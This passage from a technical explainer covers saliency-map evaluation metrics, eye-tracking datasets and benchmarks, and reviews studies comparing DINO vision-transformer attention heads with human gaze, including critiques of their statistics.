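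AUC depends only on the order of the values. An almost flat map with values of 0.26, 0.25, 0.245 and 0.245 also scores 0.81, although it is a much worse estimate of the probabilities.

Shuffled AUC (sAUC) uses the same formula but takes the comparison locations from people's fixations on other images. Most of these fixations are near the centre, so a map gains nothing on average by being bright there. In the example, the model scores 0.70 and the centre bias alone scores 0.60. The centre bias scores about 0.5 over a whole dataset, but it scores higher here because no fixation happened to fall in cells three and four.

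Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the fixations:

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s(x_i)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

The model's map has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.166, so cell one has a rescaled value of 1.51 and cell two 0.30. The NSS is (3 × 1.51 + 0.30)/4 = 1.21. The centre bias scores 1.00, since both fixated cells lie one standard deviation above its mean. Unlike AUC, NSS depends on the size of the values, and bright regions where nobody looked lower the score.

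Information gain (IG) requires a probability distribution *p* and a baseline *b*:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{p(x_i)}{b(x_i)}$$

With the centre bias as the baseline, the model gains (3 log₂ 1.25 + log₂ 0.75)/4 = 0.14 bit per fixation, so it gives the fixated cells about 10% more probability than the centre bias does, as a geometric average. Over a uniform map it gains 0.82 bit, but the centre bias alone gains 0.68 of that. If a paper reports only the gain over a uniform map, most of that gain may come from people's tendency to look near the middle.

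Information gain severely penalises a map that gives almost no probability to a place where somebody looked. If the model had given cell two a probability of zero, its score would have been minus infinity. Software usually adds a tiny constant to prevent this, but the penalty remains large. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) used one viewer's fixation map to predict the other viewers' fixations. The map had an AUC of 0.80 but an information gain of −8.49 bits, because it was almost empty outside the few places that viewer looked at. An object mask with zeros in the background is also heavily penalised if anyone looked at the background.

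### Measures that use a blurred map

The other three measures compare the prediction with a measured fixation map *q*, made by blurring the recorded fixations. Correlation (CC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the pixels of the two maps:

$$\mathrm{CC} = \frac{\sum_j (s_j-\mu_s)(q_j-\mu_q)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (s_j-\mu_s)^2 \sum_j (q_j-\mu_q)^2}}$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and similarity (SIM) treat both maps as distributions that sum to 1:

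$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j}, \qquad \mathrm{SIM} = \sum_j \min(p_j, q_j)$$

KL is the only one of the seven for which lower is better. SIM is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. Without any blur, the measured map in the example is 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the scores are:

| | Model | Centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Shuffled AUC | 0.70 | 0.60 |
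| NSS | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Information gain over centre bias, bits | 0.14 | 0 |
| CC | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| SIM | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| KL, bits (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The difference in KL, 0.14 bit, equals the information gain. This holds exactly only without blur.

CC penalises missed and falsely highlighted regions equally, while KL and SIM penalise missed regions more. Bylinskii and colleagues tested this on the measured fixation maps of MIT300, a dataset of 300 photographs, by setting a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. CC fell from 1.00 to 0.85 and AUC from 0.92 to 0.85. KL rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 of a uniform map.

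All three also depend on the width of the blur, usually a σ of 1 degree of visual angle. SIM is the most sensitive to it. Even a prediction centred on exactly the right spot gets a much lower SIM score if its blur is too wide or too narrow.

### Why one map cannot be best on every measure

Suppose that fixations on the four-cell image follow the model's probabilities, so that its map is a perfect prediction. Even so, dividing the map by the centre bias, which gives 1.25, 0.75, 1 and 1, raises the expected shuffled AUC from 0.54 to 0.56. The same division lowers the expected AUC from 0.68 to 0.58 and the expected NSS from 0.66 to 0.28.

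Kümmerer and colleagues resolve the conflict by separating the model from the map. The model predicts a probability density, and one then computes from it the map with the highest expected score on each measure, assuming that the density is right:

- For NSS and information gain, the best map is the density itself. It is also best for AUC, as is any other map with the same ranking.
- For shuffled AUC, it is the density divided by the centre bias.
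- For KL, it is the density blurred in the same way as the measured map. This is also very nearly the best map for CC.
- For SIM, no formula exists, so they search for the map numerically. The result depends on how many fixations each image has.

The argument for information gain is short. If fixations follow *p* and one submits the map *q̂*, the expected score is

$$\sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{\hat q_j}{b_j} = \sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{p_j}{b_j} - \sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{p_j}{\hat q_j}$$

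The first sum doesn't depend on the submitted map. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when *q̂* = *p*. Submitting one's actual estimate of the probabilities therefore gives the highest expected score.

The penalties for using the wrong map are large. Kümmerer and colleagues computed five maps from the density predicted by DeepGaze II, a deep network trained on fixations, and scored them on the MIT1003 dataset:

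| Map made for | AUC | sAUC | NSS | IG | CC | KL | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.884 | 0.737 | 1.33 | −0.08 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Shuffled AUC | 0.792 | 0.778 | 1.01 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 0.40 |
| NSS and IG | 0.884 | 0.737 | 2.49 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| CC and KL | 0.881 | 0.722 | 2.33 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| SIM | 0.880 | 0.722 | 2.31 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

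All five rows come from the same model, yet its NSS ranges from 1.01 to 2.49. The wrong map can also reverse a ranking. When Kümmerer and colleagues used CC to evaluate unblurred densities, another network, SalGAN, scored higher than DeepGaze II, 0.75 to 0.73. With the right maps, DeepGaze II scored higher, 0.81 to 0.76.

An attention map isn't a fixation density, and its contrast depends on the softmax rather than on how people spread their fixations. A low NSS may mean that the map is bright in the wrong places, or only that its values are too flat or too peaked. AUC can help distinguish these cases because changing the contrast doesn't affect it.

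### The centre bias as a baseline

People look near the middle of an image partly because photographers put their subjects there. Viewers in a laboratory also tend to look at the middle of the screen whatever it shows. On MIT300, Bylinskii and colleagues got an AUC of 0.78 from a Gaussian blob in the centre of every image, almost as high as the 0.80 from one viewer's fixation map. An attention map may therefore reach an AUC of 0.78 only because DINO's heads also attend more to the middle.

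Centre bias is a bigger problem on CAT2000, a dataset of 4,000 images in 20 categories. Borji and Itti (2015) collected it because they feared that models were overfitting to small, biased datasets, but its own centre bias is very strong. In the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *results CAT2000* table, with entries up to May 2024, the centre bias alone has an AUC of 0.84, higher than 21 of the 29 models, and only one model has a higher NSS. Many of these models are at a disadvantage because they contain no centre bias fitted to the dataset, but an unadapted attention map has the same disadvantage.

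A Gaussian blob is often too simple as a baseline. The usual alternative is a density made by blurring the fixations from all other images in the dataset. Leaving out the image under test prevents its fixations from leaking into the baseline, but it can cause another error. In the CAT2000 table, the centre bias has a shuffled AUC of 0.12 instead of the expected 0.5. The benchmark makes the map for this measure by dividing the density by the overall centre bias. Because the numerator excludes each image's own fixations, the ratio is probably slightly too low where people looked. On COCO-Freeview, where the baseline comes from separate training images, it scores 0.50.

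### The datasets and the benchmark

The *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*, by Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues, is the main public leaderboard for fixation prediction. It began in 2019 as the successor to a benchmark MIT had run since 2012. The fixations for its test images are secret, so nobody can tune a model to them. Participants can submit either a fixation density, from which the benchmark computes the right map for each measure, or a finished map, which it scores unchanged. A raw attention map submitted as a finished map is likely to lose points on several measures.

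| | Images | Viewers per image | Task | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT1003 | 1,003 | 15 | free viewing, 3 seconds | eyes |
| MIT300 | 300, all for testing | 39 | free viewing, 2 or 3 seconds | eyes |
| CAT2000 | 2,000 for training, 2,000 for testing | 24 | free viewing, 5 seconds | eyes |
| COCO-Freeview | 1,000 in the test set | 10 | free viewing, 5 seconds | eyes |
| SALICON | 10,000 for training, 5,000 for validation, 5,000 for testing | online workers | exploring the image with a mouse | mouse |

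Most of the details come from the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *datasets* page and, for SALICON, from Papers With Code 2's *SALICON* page. For MIT300, the benchmark gives a viewing time of 3 seconds, while Bylinskii and colleagues give 2.

Viewers in "free viewing" experiments can still receive instructions. For MIT300, the experimenters told viewers to look closely because a memory test would follow, though it never did. They also discarded the first fixation on each image, because viewers had been looking at a cross just before the image appeared and keeping that fixation would make the centre bias look stronger than it is.

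SALICON is large because it records mouse movements instead of eye movements, so it doesn't need an eye tracker. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025), in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, trained a model on five eye-tracking datasets and applied it to SALICON, where it did slightly worse than the centre bias until they adjusted it to the new data. Mouse tracking may not be the only reason, since SALICON's workers also viewed the images outside a laboratory. SALICON is useful for pretraining, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a map predicts eye movements.

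Of the five eye-tracking datasets, DAEMONS, a 2024 collection from Potsdam of eye movements during free viewing of natural scenes, differed most from the rest. The model needed higher image resolution and much less blur to fit DAEMONS, and these settings gave the worst results on the other datasets. Kümmerer and colleagues also found that some of one viewer's fixations in CAT2000 clustered in a small area far from the centre, probably because the eye tracker had failed. They removed the affected recordings.

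Scores from different software may not be comparable even on the same dataset. The old MIT code counted several fixations on one pixel as one, and took the comparison points for shuffled AUC from only ten other images. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark counts every fixation and takes comparison points from all other images. File format also affects scores. Saving DeepGaze II's density as an 8-bit image lowered its AUC from 0.884 to 0.879, because many small values became equal.

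### Inter-observer consistency

People don't all look at the same places, so no single map can predict every fixation. Inter-observer consistency estimates how much is predictable by using some viewers' fixations to predict another's. The benchmark and the 2025 paper by Kümmerer and colleagues do this by leaving out one viewer at a time. In the 2025 version, the prediction for viewer *v* is

$$p_{-v} = w_1 k_{-v} + w_2 b + w_3 u$$

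where *k<sub>−v</sub>* is the blurred map of everyone else's fixations on the image, *b* is the centre bias and *u* is a uniform map. The weights sum to 1, and Kümmerer and colleagues fit them and the width of the blur separately for each image. They then score the prediction on the fixations of the viewer they left out, and average over viewers.

This gives a lower bound because a handful of people is a small sample. Blurring all the fixations together, including those of the viewer being predicted, gives an upper bound. On the COCO-Freeview validation images, the two bounds were 0.87 and 1.51 bits over the centre bias, so the uncertainty is large.

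Bylinskii and colleagues instead used groups of *n* viewers to predict other groups of *n*, with *n* from 1 to 19, and fitted the curve *an<sup>b</sup>* + *c* to the scores, where *b* is negative. As *n* grows, the curve approaches *c*, the estimated score for infinitely many viewers. For NSS on MIT300, this limit was 3.29, whereas predicting one viewer from the others gives 2.85. A model's score as a percentage of human consistency therefore depends on which estimate is used.

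A model can score higher than the leave-one-out estimate. If nine people view a street scene and only one looks at a small sign, their blurred map gives the sign little weight, although the tenth viewer may well read it. A network trained on thousands of images can learn that people often read signs, and so predict the tenth viewer's fixation better than the nine viewers' map does. That map also spreads each fixation into a round blob, while a network's map can follow the shape of a face or a word.

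The benchmark results are consistent with this explanation. The DINOv2-based model of Kümmerer and colleagues exceeds the estimate by 0.21 bit on COCO-Freeview, which has 10 viewers per image, and by 0.02 bit on CAT2000, which has 24. It falls 0.08 bit short on MIT300, which has 39. Other differences between the datasets may also contribute. A model can exceed the estimate without capturing everything predictable about gaze, and Kümmerer and colleagues still found clear errors in theirs, such as too little weight on abstract drawings.

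Individual viewers can also be hard to predict even when average agreement is high. Wu, Konermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cross-Subject and Cross-Device Consistency in Visual Fixation Prediction*, showed 300 MIT1003 images to nine people wearing eye-tracking glasses. The group's average map matched the original recordings fairly well on simple images, with an overall AUC of 0.84, but individuals matched the average only weakly. They report 243,000 "fixations", which is the number of camera frames in 3 seconds at 30 frames per second, multiplied by 300 images and nine people. They evidently counted every gaze sample, including those recorded while the eye was moving, which makes their scores hard to compare with others.

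### A fair test of an attention map

A test that separates the map's content from its contrast, its centre bias and the luck of choosing a good head could go as follows:

1. Split the images into a selection set and a test set before computing any scores. MIT1003 has no official split, so the report should specify the one used.
2. Choose the layer, the heads and the way of combining them on the selection set only. If all 144 heads of ViT-B were equally good and their errors were independent, luck alone would put the best-scoring head about 2.6 standard errors above their true score.
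3. Resize the whole image without cropping, and upsample the attention map to the size at which people's fixations were recorded. Then choose a blur on the selection set. Blurring can help or hurt. In the 2017 tests on MIT1003, it raised the NSS of AIM, an older model, from 1.50 to 1.52 but lowered that of DeepGaze II from 2.49 to 2.33.
4. Turn the map into a density by adjusting its contrast and multiplying by a centre bias:

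$$p_j = \frac{g(s_j)\,c_j}{\sum_m g(s_m)\,c_m}$$

For older models, Kümmerer and colleagues let *g* be a rising function made of 20 straight segments and let *c* depend on the distance from the centre. They fitted both to maximise information gain on the same images they later scored. With so few parameters, this probably inflated the scores only slightly, but fitting on the selection set avoids this problem.

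5. Score the centre bias alone on the test set. Then put the attention map of a randomly chosen other image through the same steps. If the wrong image's map does nearly as well as the right one, the score comes mostly from position.
6. Report the information gain over the centre bias, along with NSS and shuffled AUC, using the right map for each. Give the AUC of the raw map as well, since steps 3 and 4 add information about human gaze that DINO didn't supply.
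7. Compute the uncertainty by resampling whole images. Fixations on the same image aren't independent, so treating 40 of them as 40 separate tests would make the result look more certain than it is.

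## Do unadapted attention maps match where people look?

Some of DINO's attention heads come close to matching where viewers look in videos of people, although DINO was trained without gaze data. The main evidence comes from *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025), which compared the heads with eye-tracking recordings. Only a minority of heads match well, and the match weakens when no human characters are on screen.

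### Comparing attention heads with viewers

Yamamoto and colleagues trained 36 vision transformers on ImageNet, half with DINO and half with labels. Each half had six networks with 4 layers, six with 8 and six with 12. All had 16-pixel patches and six heads per layer, and were trained for 300 epochs. Because the architectures and images were the same, any difference between the halves comes from the training recipe.

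The gaze recordings came from two earlier experiments. In one, 104 people watched a 77-second video made of 12 short clips from films and television, all with human characters. Half had autism and half had typical development, with 27 adults and 25 children in each half. In the other, 63 adults each watched about 40 clips from a set of 200 Hollywood clips, each about 30 seconds long. Of the 200, 120 came from dramas and similar films, 40 from cartoons, and 40 from documentaries or nature films.

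The comparison reduced each head's map to one point per frame:

1. Run each video frame through the network separately, which leaves out all information about motion.
2. Enlarge each head's class-token map to the size of the frame and blur it with a box 32 pixels wide.
3. Take the brightest point as the head's "gaze" for that frame.
4. For every pair of viewers, and for every head and viewer, measure the distance between the two gaze points at each moment and take the median over the video:

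$$d_{ij} = \underset{t}{\mathrm{median}}\,\left\| v_i(t) - v_j(t) \right\|$$

5. Arrange the viewers in a 32-dimensional space so that the distances between them match these medians as closely as possible, a technique called multidimensional scaling. Then place each head in the same space according to its distances from the viewers.

A head's score is its distance from the median of all human viewers in this space. A small score means the head's gaze was typical of people.

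Yamamoto and colleagues used the five best heads of each network for their statistical tests. Of the nine groups they compared with typical adults, only the heads of the 12-layer DINO networks did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). The other eight groups, including typical children and autistic viewers, all differed (p < 0.001). The supervised networks were farther from people than the DINO networks at every depth, and the classical model GBVS was farther still. Three networks trained on human fixations, including a later version of DeepGaze II, fell among the typical adults.

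In the 12-layer DINO networks, attention matched gaze best a few layers before the last. The median distance fell until layers 8 and 9 and then rose again, and most of the best heads were in layers 9 and 10. People usually draw the last layer, so they will probably miss these heads.

In the second set of recordings, the results for dramas were similar to those for the first video. Agreement with human gaze was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films, where GBVS's predictions came closer to where people looked. The networks trained on fixations stayed within the range of human viewers in all three genres, so they are the safer choice for images without people.

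### Face heads, figure heads and background heads

Yamamoto and colleagues then looked at how the heads in the best layers differ from each other. They took layers 7 and 8 of the six 8-layer DINO networks and layers 9 and 10 of the six 12-layer ones, which gives 144 heads. They clustered the heads by the similarity of their attention maps on the video frames, and a vote among 24 measures of cluster quality favoured three groups:

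| Group | Heads | Where the attention goes | Distance from human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face heads | 24 | faces, with a peak on the main character's | smallest |
| Figure heads | 92 | whole bodies, with sharp outlines | intermediate |
| Background heads | 28 | everything else, often the edges of walls and ceilings | largest |

The same division appeared in photographs of animals, including a goldfish, a Komodo dragon and a rhinoceros beetle.

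The groups help explain why DINO's maps can resemble both object masks and fixation maps. The figure heads produce mask-like maps, and they outnumber the face heads by almost four to one. An average layer with six heads has about one face head, four figure heads and one background head. Suppose the face head gives a patch on the face a weight of 0.30 and a patch on the chest 0.01, while each figure head gives both patches 0.03 and the background head gives them zero. The mean over heads is then 0.070 for the face and 0.022 for the chest. The peak stays on the face, but the face-to-chest ratio drops from 30 to about 3. Averaging the heads may therefore lower NSS while leaving AUC nearly unchanged.

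The face heads also overdo it. On three clips with hand-marked eyes, mouths, noses and ears, Yamamoto and colleagues estimated how much of the time each gaze point was on each feature:

| Median share of viewing time | Face heads | Typical adults | Typical children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Mouth | 32% | 12% | 19% |
| Whole face | 92% | 65% | 66% |

Adults spend about a third of their time looking at something other than a face, whereas the face heads almost always attend to a face. On 875 animal photographs, the face heads' share for the animal's face was 85%.

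The face heads also miss changes in gaze over time. In one six-second clip of two boys talking to each other, the adult viewers switched their gaze between the boys four times, largely at the same moments. The face heads mostly stayed on the boy on the right, whose face was larger and turned to the camera. An earlier model by the same laboratory explained such switches by face size, head movement and mouth movement, but the face heads process single frames, which contain no movement.

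The adults' and the face heads' preferences for one boy over the other still correlated at 0.425 during the clip. Yamamoto and colleagues report p < 10<sup>−14</sup>, but they could only get a value that small by treating neighbouring moments as independent observations. The clip has only four switches, and so only a handful of independent observations, which makes the correlation weak evidence that the heads detect a cue other than size.

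### How strong is the evidence?

Some of the apparent benefit of depth could come from having more heads to choose from. For each network, Yamamoto and colleagues plotted the head that came closest to where people looked and tested the closest five. Those five are the top 7% of the 72 heads in a 12-layer network, but the top 21% of the 24 heads in a 4-layer network.

Selection can't explain the gap between DINO and supervised training, because both kinds of network went through the same selection with the same number of heads. There is also good evidence that the best heads didn't come out on top just by chance. Yamamoto and colleagues correlated all the heads' distances from human gaze on the first video with their distances on a second set of recordings, which used different viewers and films. The correlations were 0.91 to 0.96 for dramas, 0.88 to 0.95 for cartoons and 0.79 to 0.91 for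 nature films. They probably overstate how stable the order is among the best few heads, because they include many early-layer heads that are far from human gaze on any video. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain them. The clustering also supports this, since it used only the attention maps, and the group of heads it produced around faces was the closest to human gaze.

The p value is weaker evidence, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups are the same. The Bonferroni correction for multiple tests makes this problem worse here, since it multiplies each p value by the number of comparisons. If Yamamoto and colleagues corrected for the nine comparisons with typical adults, the uncorrected value was about 0.011, which most researchers would call significant. The correction reduces the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, but it also makes it easier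 to conclude that there is no difference. Showing equivalence requires deciding beforehand how large a difference is negligible, then showing that the true difference is very likely smaller. The 30 DINO heads in the test also came from only six networks, so they aren't 30 independent cases.

The distance measure also gives little weight to occasional large errors, because it is a median over time. Suppose that in ten frames a head's gaze is 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 20, 300, 300, 310 and 320 pixels from a viewer's. The median is 20 pixels, although the head is at least 300 pixels off in four of the frames and the mean is 132.5 pixels. A head that always stays on the main character's face can therefore score well even if it misses every glance at anybody else.

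Reducing a map to its peak also discards most of the information needed to predict fixations. Two maps can have the same peak while one puts 80% of its weight on the face and the other 5%. Yamamoto and colleagues don't report information gain or NSS for DINO's heads, and nobody can calculate either from peaks alone. Their comparison also lacks a control that always predicts the middle of the screen. The middle is a strong predictor for photographs and may well be one for films.

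The experiment is good evidence that DINO training produces some heads whose attention peaks follow the same faces as people's eyes, and that training on labels does so to a much lesser extent. It doesn't show that these heads match people's gaze as well as another human viewer does, or that their full maps are good fixation maps.

### Does self-attention group or select?

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that self-attention resembles human attention mostly in name. Human visual attention selects part of a scene for further processing and responds to goals. A vision transformer processes an image in a single forward pass, so it can at most implement the part of attention that the image itself drives, and they argue that it doesn't do this either. Self-attention compares tokens by a dot product and moves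 each token towards those that match it, so similar tokens become more similar. They identify this with relaxation labelling, an older technique in which each place in an image adjusts its interpretation to fit compatible neighbours.

They tested both halves of the claim on vision transformers from five families, none of them trained with DINO. For grouping, they made 1,800 images with four rows of shapes, in which alternate rows differed in one feature, such as hue or size. With *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> for the average output of the attention module at the two kinds of shape, the grouping index for one feature channel is

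$$GI = \frac{|a_1 - a_2|}{a_1 + a_2}$$

In a base-size ViT, the average index was above 0.2 in every layer, and in the other models it was clearly above zero in nearly all layers. These results are weaker support than they appear because the index can't be negative, so even random differences between the rows push its average above zero. Interpreting the average would require comparing it with a chance level.

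The selection test used images in which one item differs from the rest. People spot such an item almost at once, an effect called pop-out. The images came from two datasets, one of 2,514 artificial images with 49 items each and one of 2,001 photographs. The test takes the brightest point of a map, masks it, and moves to the next brightest until it reaches the odd item. For the base-size ViT, random guessing would find the item within 15 attempts in 6% of images and within 100 attempts in 40%. The attention output did worse than chance in most layers, and items that differed in colour were the easiest to find. On the photographs, in almost every layer of every model, the map's highest value on the odd item was lower than its highest value on the other items.

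Yamamoto and colleagues reply with five displays of their own. In four, the odd item differs in colour, size, shape or orientation. In the fifth, a square differs from its surroundings only in the direction of its hatching. The averaged map of DINO's face heads highlighted the odd region in all five, so these heads respond to more than faces. GBVS missed the hatched square.

But the reply doesn't settle the dispute. It relies on five displays judged by eye, whereas Mehrani and Tsotsos scored more than 4,500 images. Yamamoto and colleagues also changed both the training method and the kind of map. Mehrani and Tsotsos left out the class token and averaged the attention module's output over all its feature channels, because later layers receive that output. A distinctive item may stand out through low values in some channels, so this average needn't be high there. Scoring the class-token maps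 of both DINO and supervised networks on the larger datasets would separate the effects of the two changes.

The argument from the formula is also incomplete, because queries and keys come from different matrices. If a head had *W<sub>K</sub>* = *W<sub>Q</sub>*, it would favour similar tokens, but with *W<sub>K</sub>* = −*W<sub>Q</sub>* it would favour the least similar ones. Which tokens a head favours therefore depends on training. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, point out that attending to dissimilar tokens can be useful because it brings in context. They found a preference for similar tokens in the early layers of many vision transformers, especially those trained to classify.

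A single layer can also both group and select patches. The patch tokens' rows of the attention matrix can group patches that belong together, while the class token's row gives some patches more weight than others. Yamamoto and colleagues measured only the class token's row. Mehrani and Tsotsos are right that the attention computation takes no goal as input, so an image's map is the same whatever a viewer is trying to do.

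It is also unclear how much pop-out matters for predicting gaze in ordinary scenes. The three networks trained on human fixations matched viewers in every film genre, even though they failed to highlight the odd item in Yamamoto and colleagues' displays.

### DINO features and human object grouping

The claim about grouping has better support for DINO than for the models that Mehrani and Tsotsos tested. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026), Adeli, Ahn and colleagues showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots were on the same object. One dot was always in the centre, and the other was about 3 or 6 degrees away. The 255 photographs, each with four placements of the outer dot, gave 1,020 different trials. The students were right 90% of the time and answered faster when the dots were on the same object, especially if the dots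 were close together.

For each network, Adeli and colleagues trained a small readout on the features of the two patches under the dots, using about 30,000 similar examples:

| Network | Same/different judgements correct, % |
|---|---|
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 91.9 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 89.0 |
| DINOv3 distilled into a convolutional network | 86.7 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 80.7 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 76.5 |
| Trained with labels, ViT-B (two versions) | 72.2 and 70.6 |
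| Trained with labels, convolutional (two versions) | 67.4 and 60.0 |

A second readout predicted how long the students took on each trial, and the networks ranked in a broadly similar order. These predictions tended to be better for networks in which patches within an object were more similar to each other, relative to patches outside it (a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine networks).

Adeli and colleagues also tested for a cause, since comparing nine networks that differ in many ways can't establish one. They fine-tuned the four supervised networks to reproduce DINOv3's table of similarities between patches, the kind that Gram anchoring preserves. Accuracy rose by roughly 8 to 18 points, and predictions of response time improved in all four. This is fairly strong evidence that the similarities between patches contribute to human-like grouping.

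The benchmark does not directly measure where people look. The students had to keep their eyes on the central dot, and a trial ended if their gaze moved by more than one degree. The benchmark also tests patch features, not the class token's attention. The original DINO scored below MAE on it, although DINO is the method whose heads came close to human gaze in Yamamoto and colleagues' experiment. Evidently, a network can have heads that attend to the face people look at even if it is only moderately good at grouping patches.

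### Gaze comparisons with other networks

Comparisons with other kinds of network show that a map can easily appear human-like. For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. One group described the scene, and the other described what somebody in the picture was paying attention to. The researchers then trained four captioning models for the same two tasks. Each model used a convolutional network or a vision transformer to encode the image, and an LSTM (an older recurrent design) or a transformer to decode it into a caption. The attention maps show how much weight the decoder gave each image region, averaged over the words of the caption.

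They correlated each map's ranking of pixels with each person's fixation map and divided the result by the average correlation between two people. They then repeated this after removing what a centre bias could predict. The table includes Molmo, a much larger public model, and three baselines:

| % of the agreement between two people | Describing the scene | Same, centre bias removed | Describing a person's attention | Same, centre bias removed |
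|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
| Molmo | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |
| Centre bias alone | 94 | −3 | 74 | −2 |
| GBVS | 92 | 21 | 76 | 20 |
| Outlines of all people | 80 | 72 | 98 | 92 |

When people described the scene, the centre bias alone beat all four trained models. GBVS scored very well at first, but lost most of its score when Christian and colleagues removed the centre bias. Yamamoto and colleagues made no such correction, yet GBVS did badly in their comparison, so a preference for the centre was evidently not enough to do well there.

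The percentages also make the match look closer than it is. Two people's fixation maps correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.27, because each person made few fixations and the maps are noisy, so a score of 89% corresponds to a correlation of 0.22 to 0.24. The measure also uses only ranks, so a nearly flat map can come close to the human score if its tiny differences are in the right order. The LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 image regions, while people's fixations covered the equivalent of 18 to 26.

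The choice of decoder explained nearly five times as much of the variation in the scores as the choice of encoder. But the decoders also differed in size and depth, so the attention mechanism may not be the reason the decoder mattered more.

Christian and colleagues selected heads more carefully than most. They used five-fold cross-validation, choosing the best head of each transformer decoder on four fifths of the photographs and scoring it on the rest. Each decoder's best head was the same in every fold, and choosing it on the test images would have raised the correlation by at most 0.003. So with 200 photographs and one head clearly better than the others, choosing a head by its match with gaze on the test images inflates the score very little. This somewhat supports Yamamoto and colleagues' selection, though the networks are different.

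Human fixations on the same photographs also changed with the task. The average fixation maps for the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.66. A DINO map doesn't change with the task, so it can't match both.

Stefani and colleagues compared explanation maps with gaze instead of raw attention. They trained three networks to classify birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions, using gaze only for the final comparison. The vision transformer's maps came from a relevance method by Chefer and colleagues. The third network was Vision Mamba, which processes the patches as a sequence without self-attention. On the test images, the average Pearson correlations with human gaze were:

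| | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Vision transformer, relevance | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Vision Mamba, relevance | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

The results depended as much on the subject of the image as on the network. Images of birds and faces usually show a single object near the middle, which could produce high correlations even if the network contributed little, and the comparison includes no centre baseline. On the X-rays, the ranking depended on the measure. Vision Mamba had the highest overlap with gaze (0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1) but a correlation of about zero. Stefani and colleagues take this to mean that the map covers the right region with the wrong intensities. But two nearly flat maps would also get such a score, so the overlap alone is poor evidence that the network found the right region.

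When Stefani and colleagues froze most of the vision transformer's weights, its overlap with gaze on X-rays rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but its classification accuracy fell from 81% to 74%.

None of these networks used DINO, so their results are relevant to it mainly as a warning that a centre bias, a lenient measure or an easy set of images can produce much of an apparent match.

### Why might DINO resemble human gaze?

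Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that DINO's training resembles the way an infant learns to see. The student network gets small pieces of a scene, much as the eye does over successive fixations, and has no labels. They also argue that the training maximises information. DINO's loss for a pair of crops can be split into two parts:

$$-\sum_k P_{t,k}\log P_{s,k} = \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_s) + H(P_t)$$

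Here *P<sub>t</sub>* and *P<sub>s</sub>* are the teacher's and the student's output distributions, and *H* is the entropy. A low *H*(*P<sub>t</sub>*) means that the teacher assigns each image to few categories. Centring keeps the categories in balanced use over the whole dataset, which raises the entropy of the average output. Together these increase

$$I = H\big(\mathbb{E}[P_t]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(P_t)\big]$$

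where 𝔼 is the average over images. This is the information that the category provides about the image. With DINO's 65,536 categories it can reach 16 bits, while ImageNet's 1,000 labels allow about 10.

Contrary to this account, gradient descent doesn't reduce *H*(*P<sub>t</sub>*) directly, because it changes only the student. The teacher's low temperature keeps that entropy down. A larger problem is that the formula describes the network's output and has no term for patches. Many ways of distributing attention could give an equally informative output, so the formula doesn't explain why some heads should come to attend to faces.

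Yamamoto and colleagues look for an explanation in the training images. In a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 98 had a recognisable human face and 388 had an animal with a recognisable head or face, together nearly half. A yes-or-no feature carries the most information, one bit, when it is present in half of the images. Perhaps DINO learns to detect faces because they are such an informative feature of its training set.

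However, the curve is very flat near its maximum. A feature present in 30% of images still carries 0.88 bit, so grass or sky could be almost as informative as faces. The supervised networks also trained on the same photographs, but their attention heads matched human gaze much less closely. Faces in the data may explain what DINO's face heads detect, but not why training with labels gave a different result. Retraining DINO on ImageNet with the faces blurred would test the idea directly.

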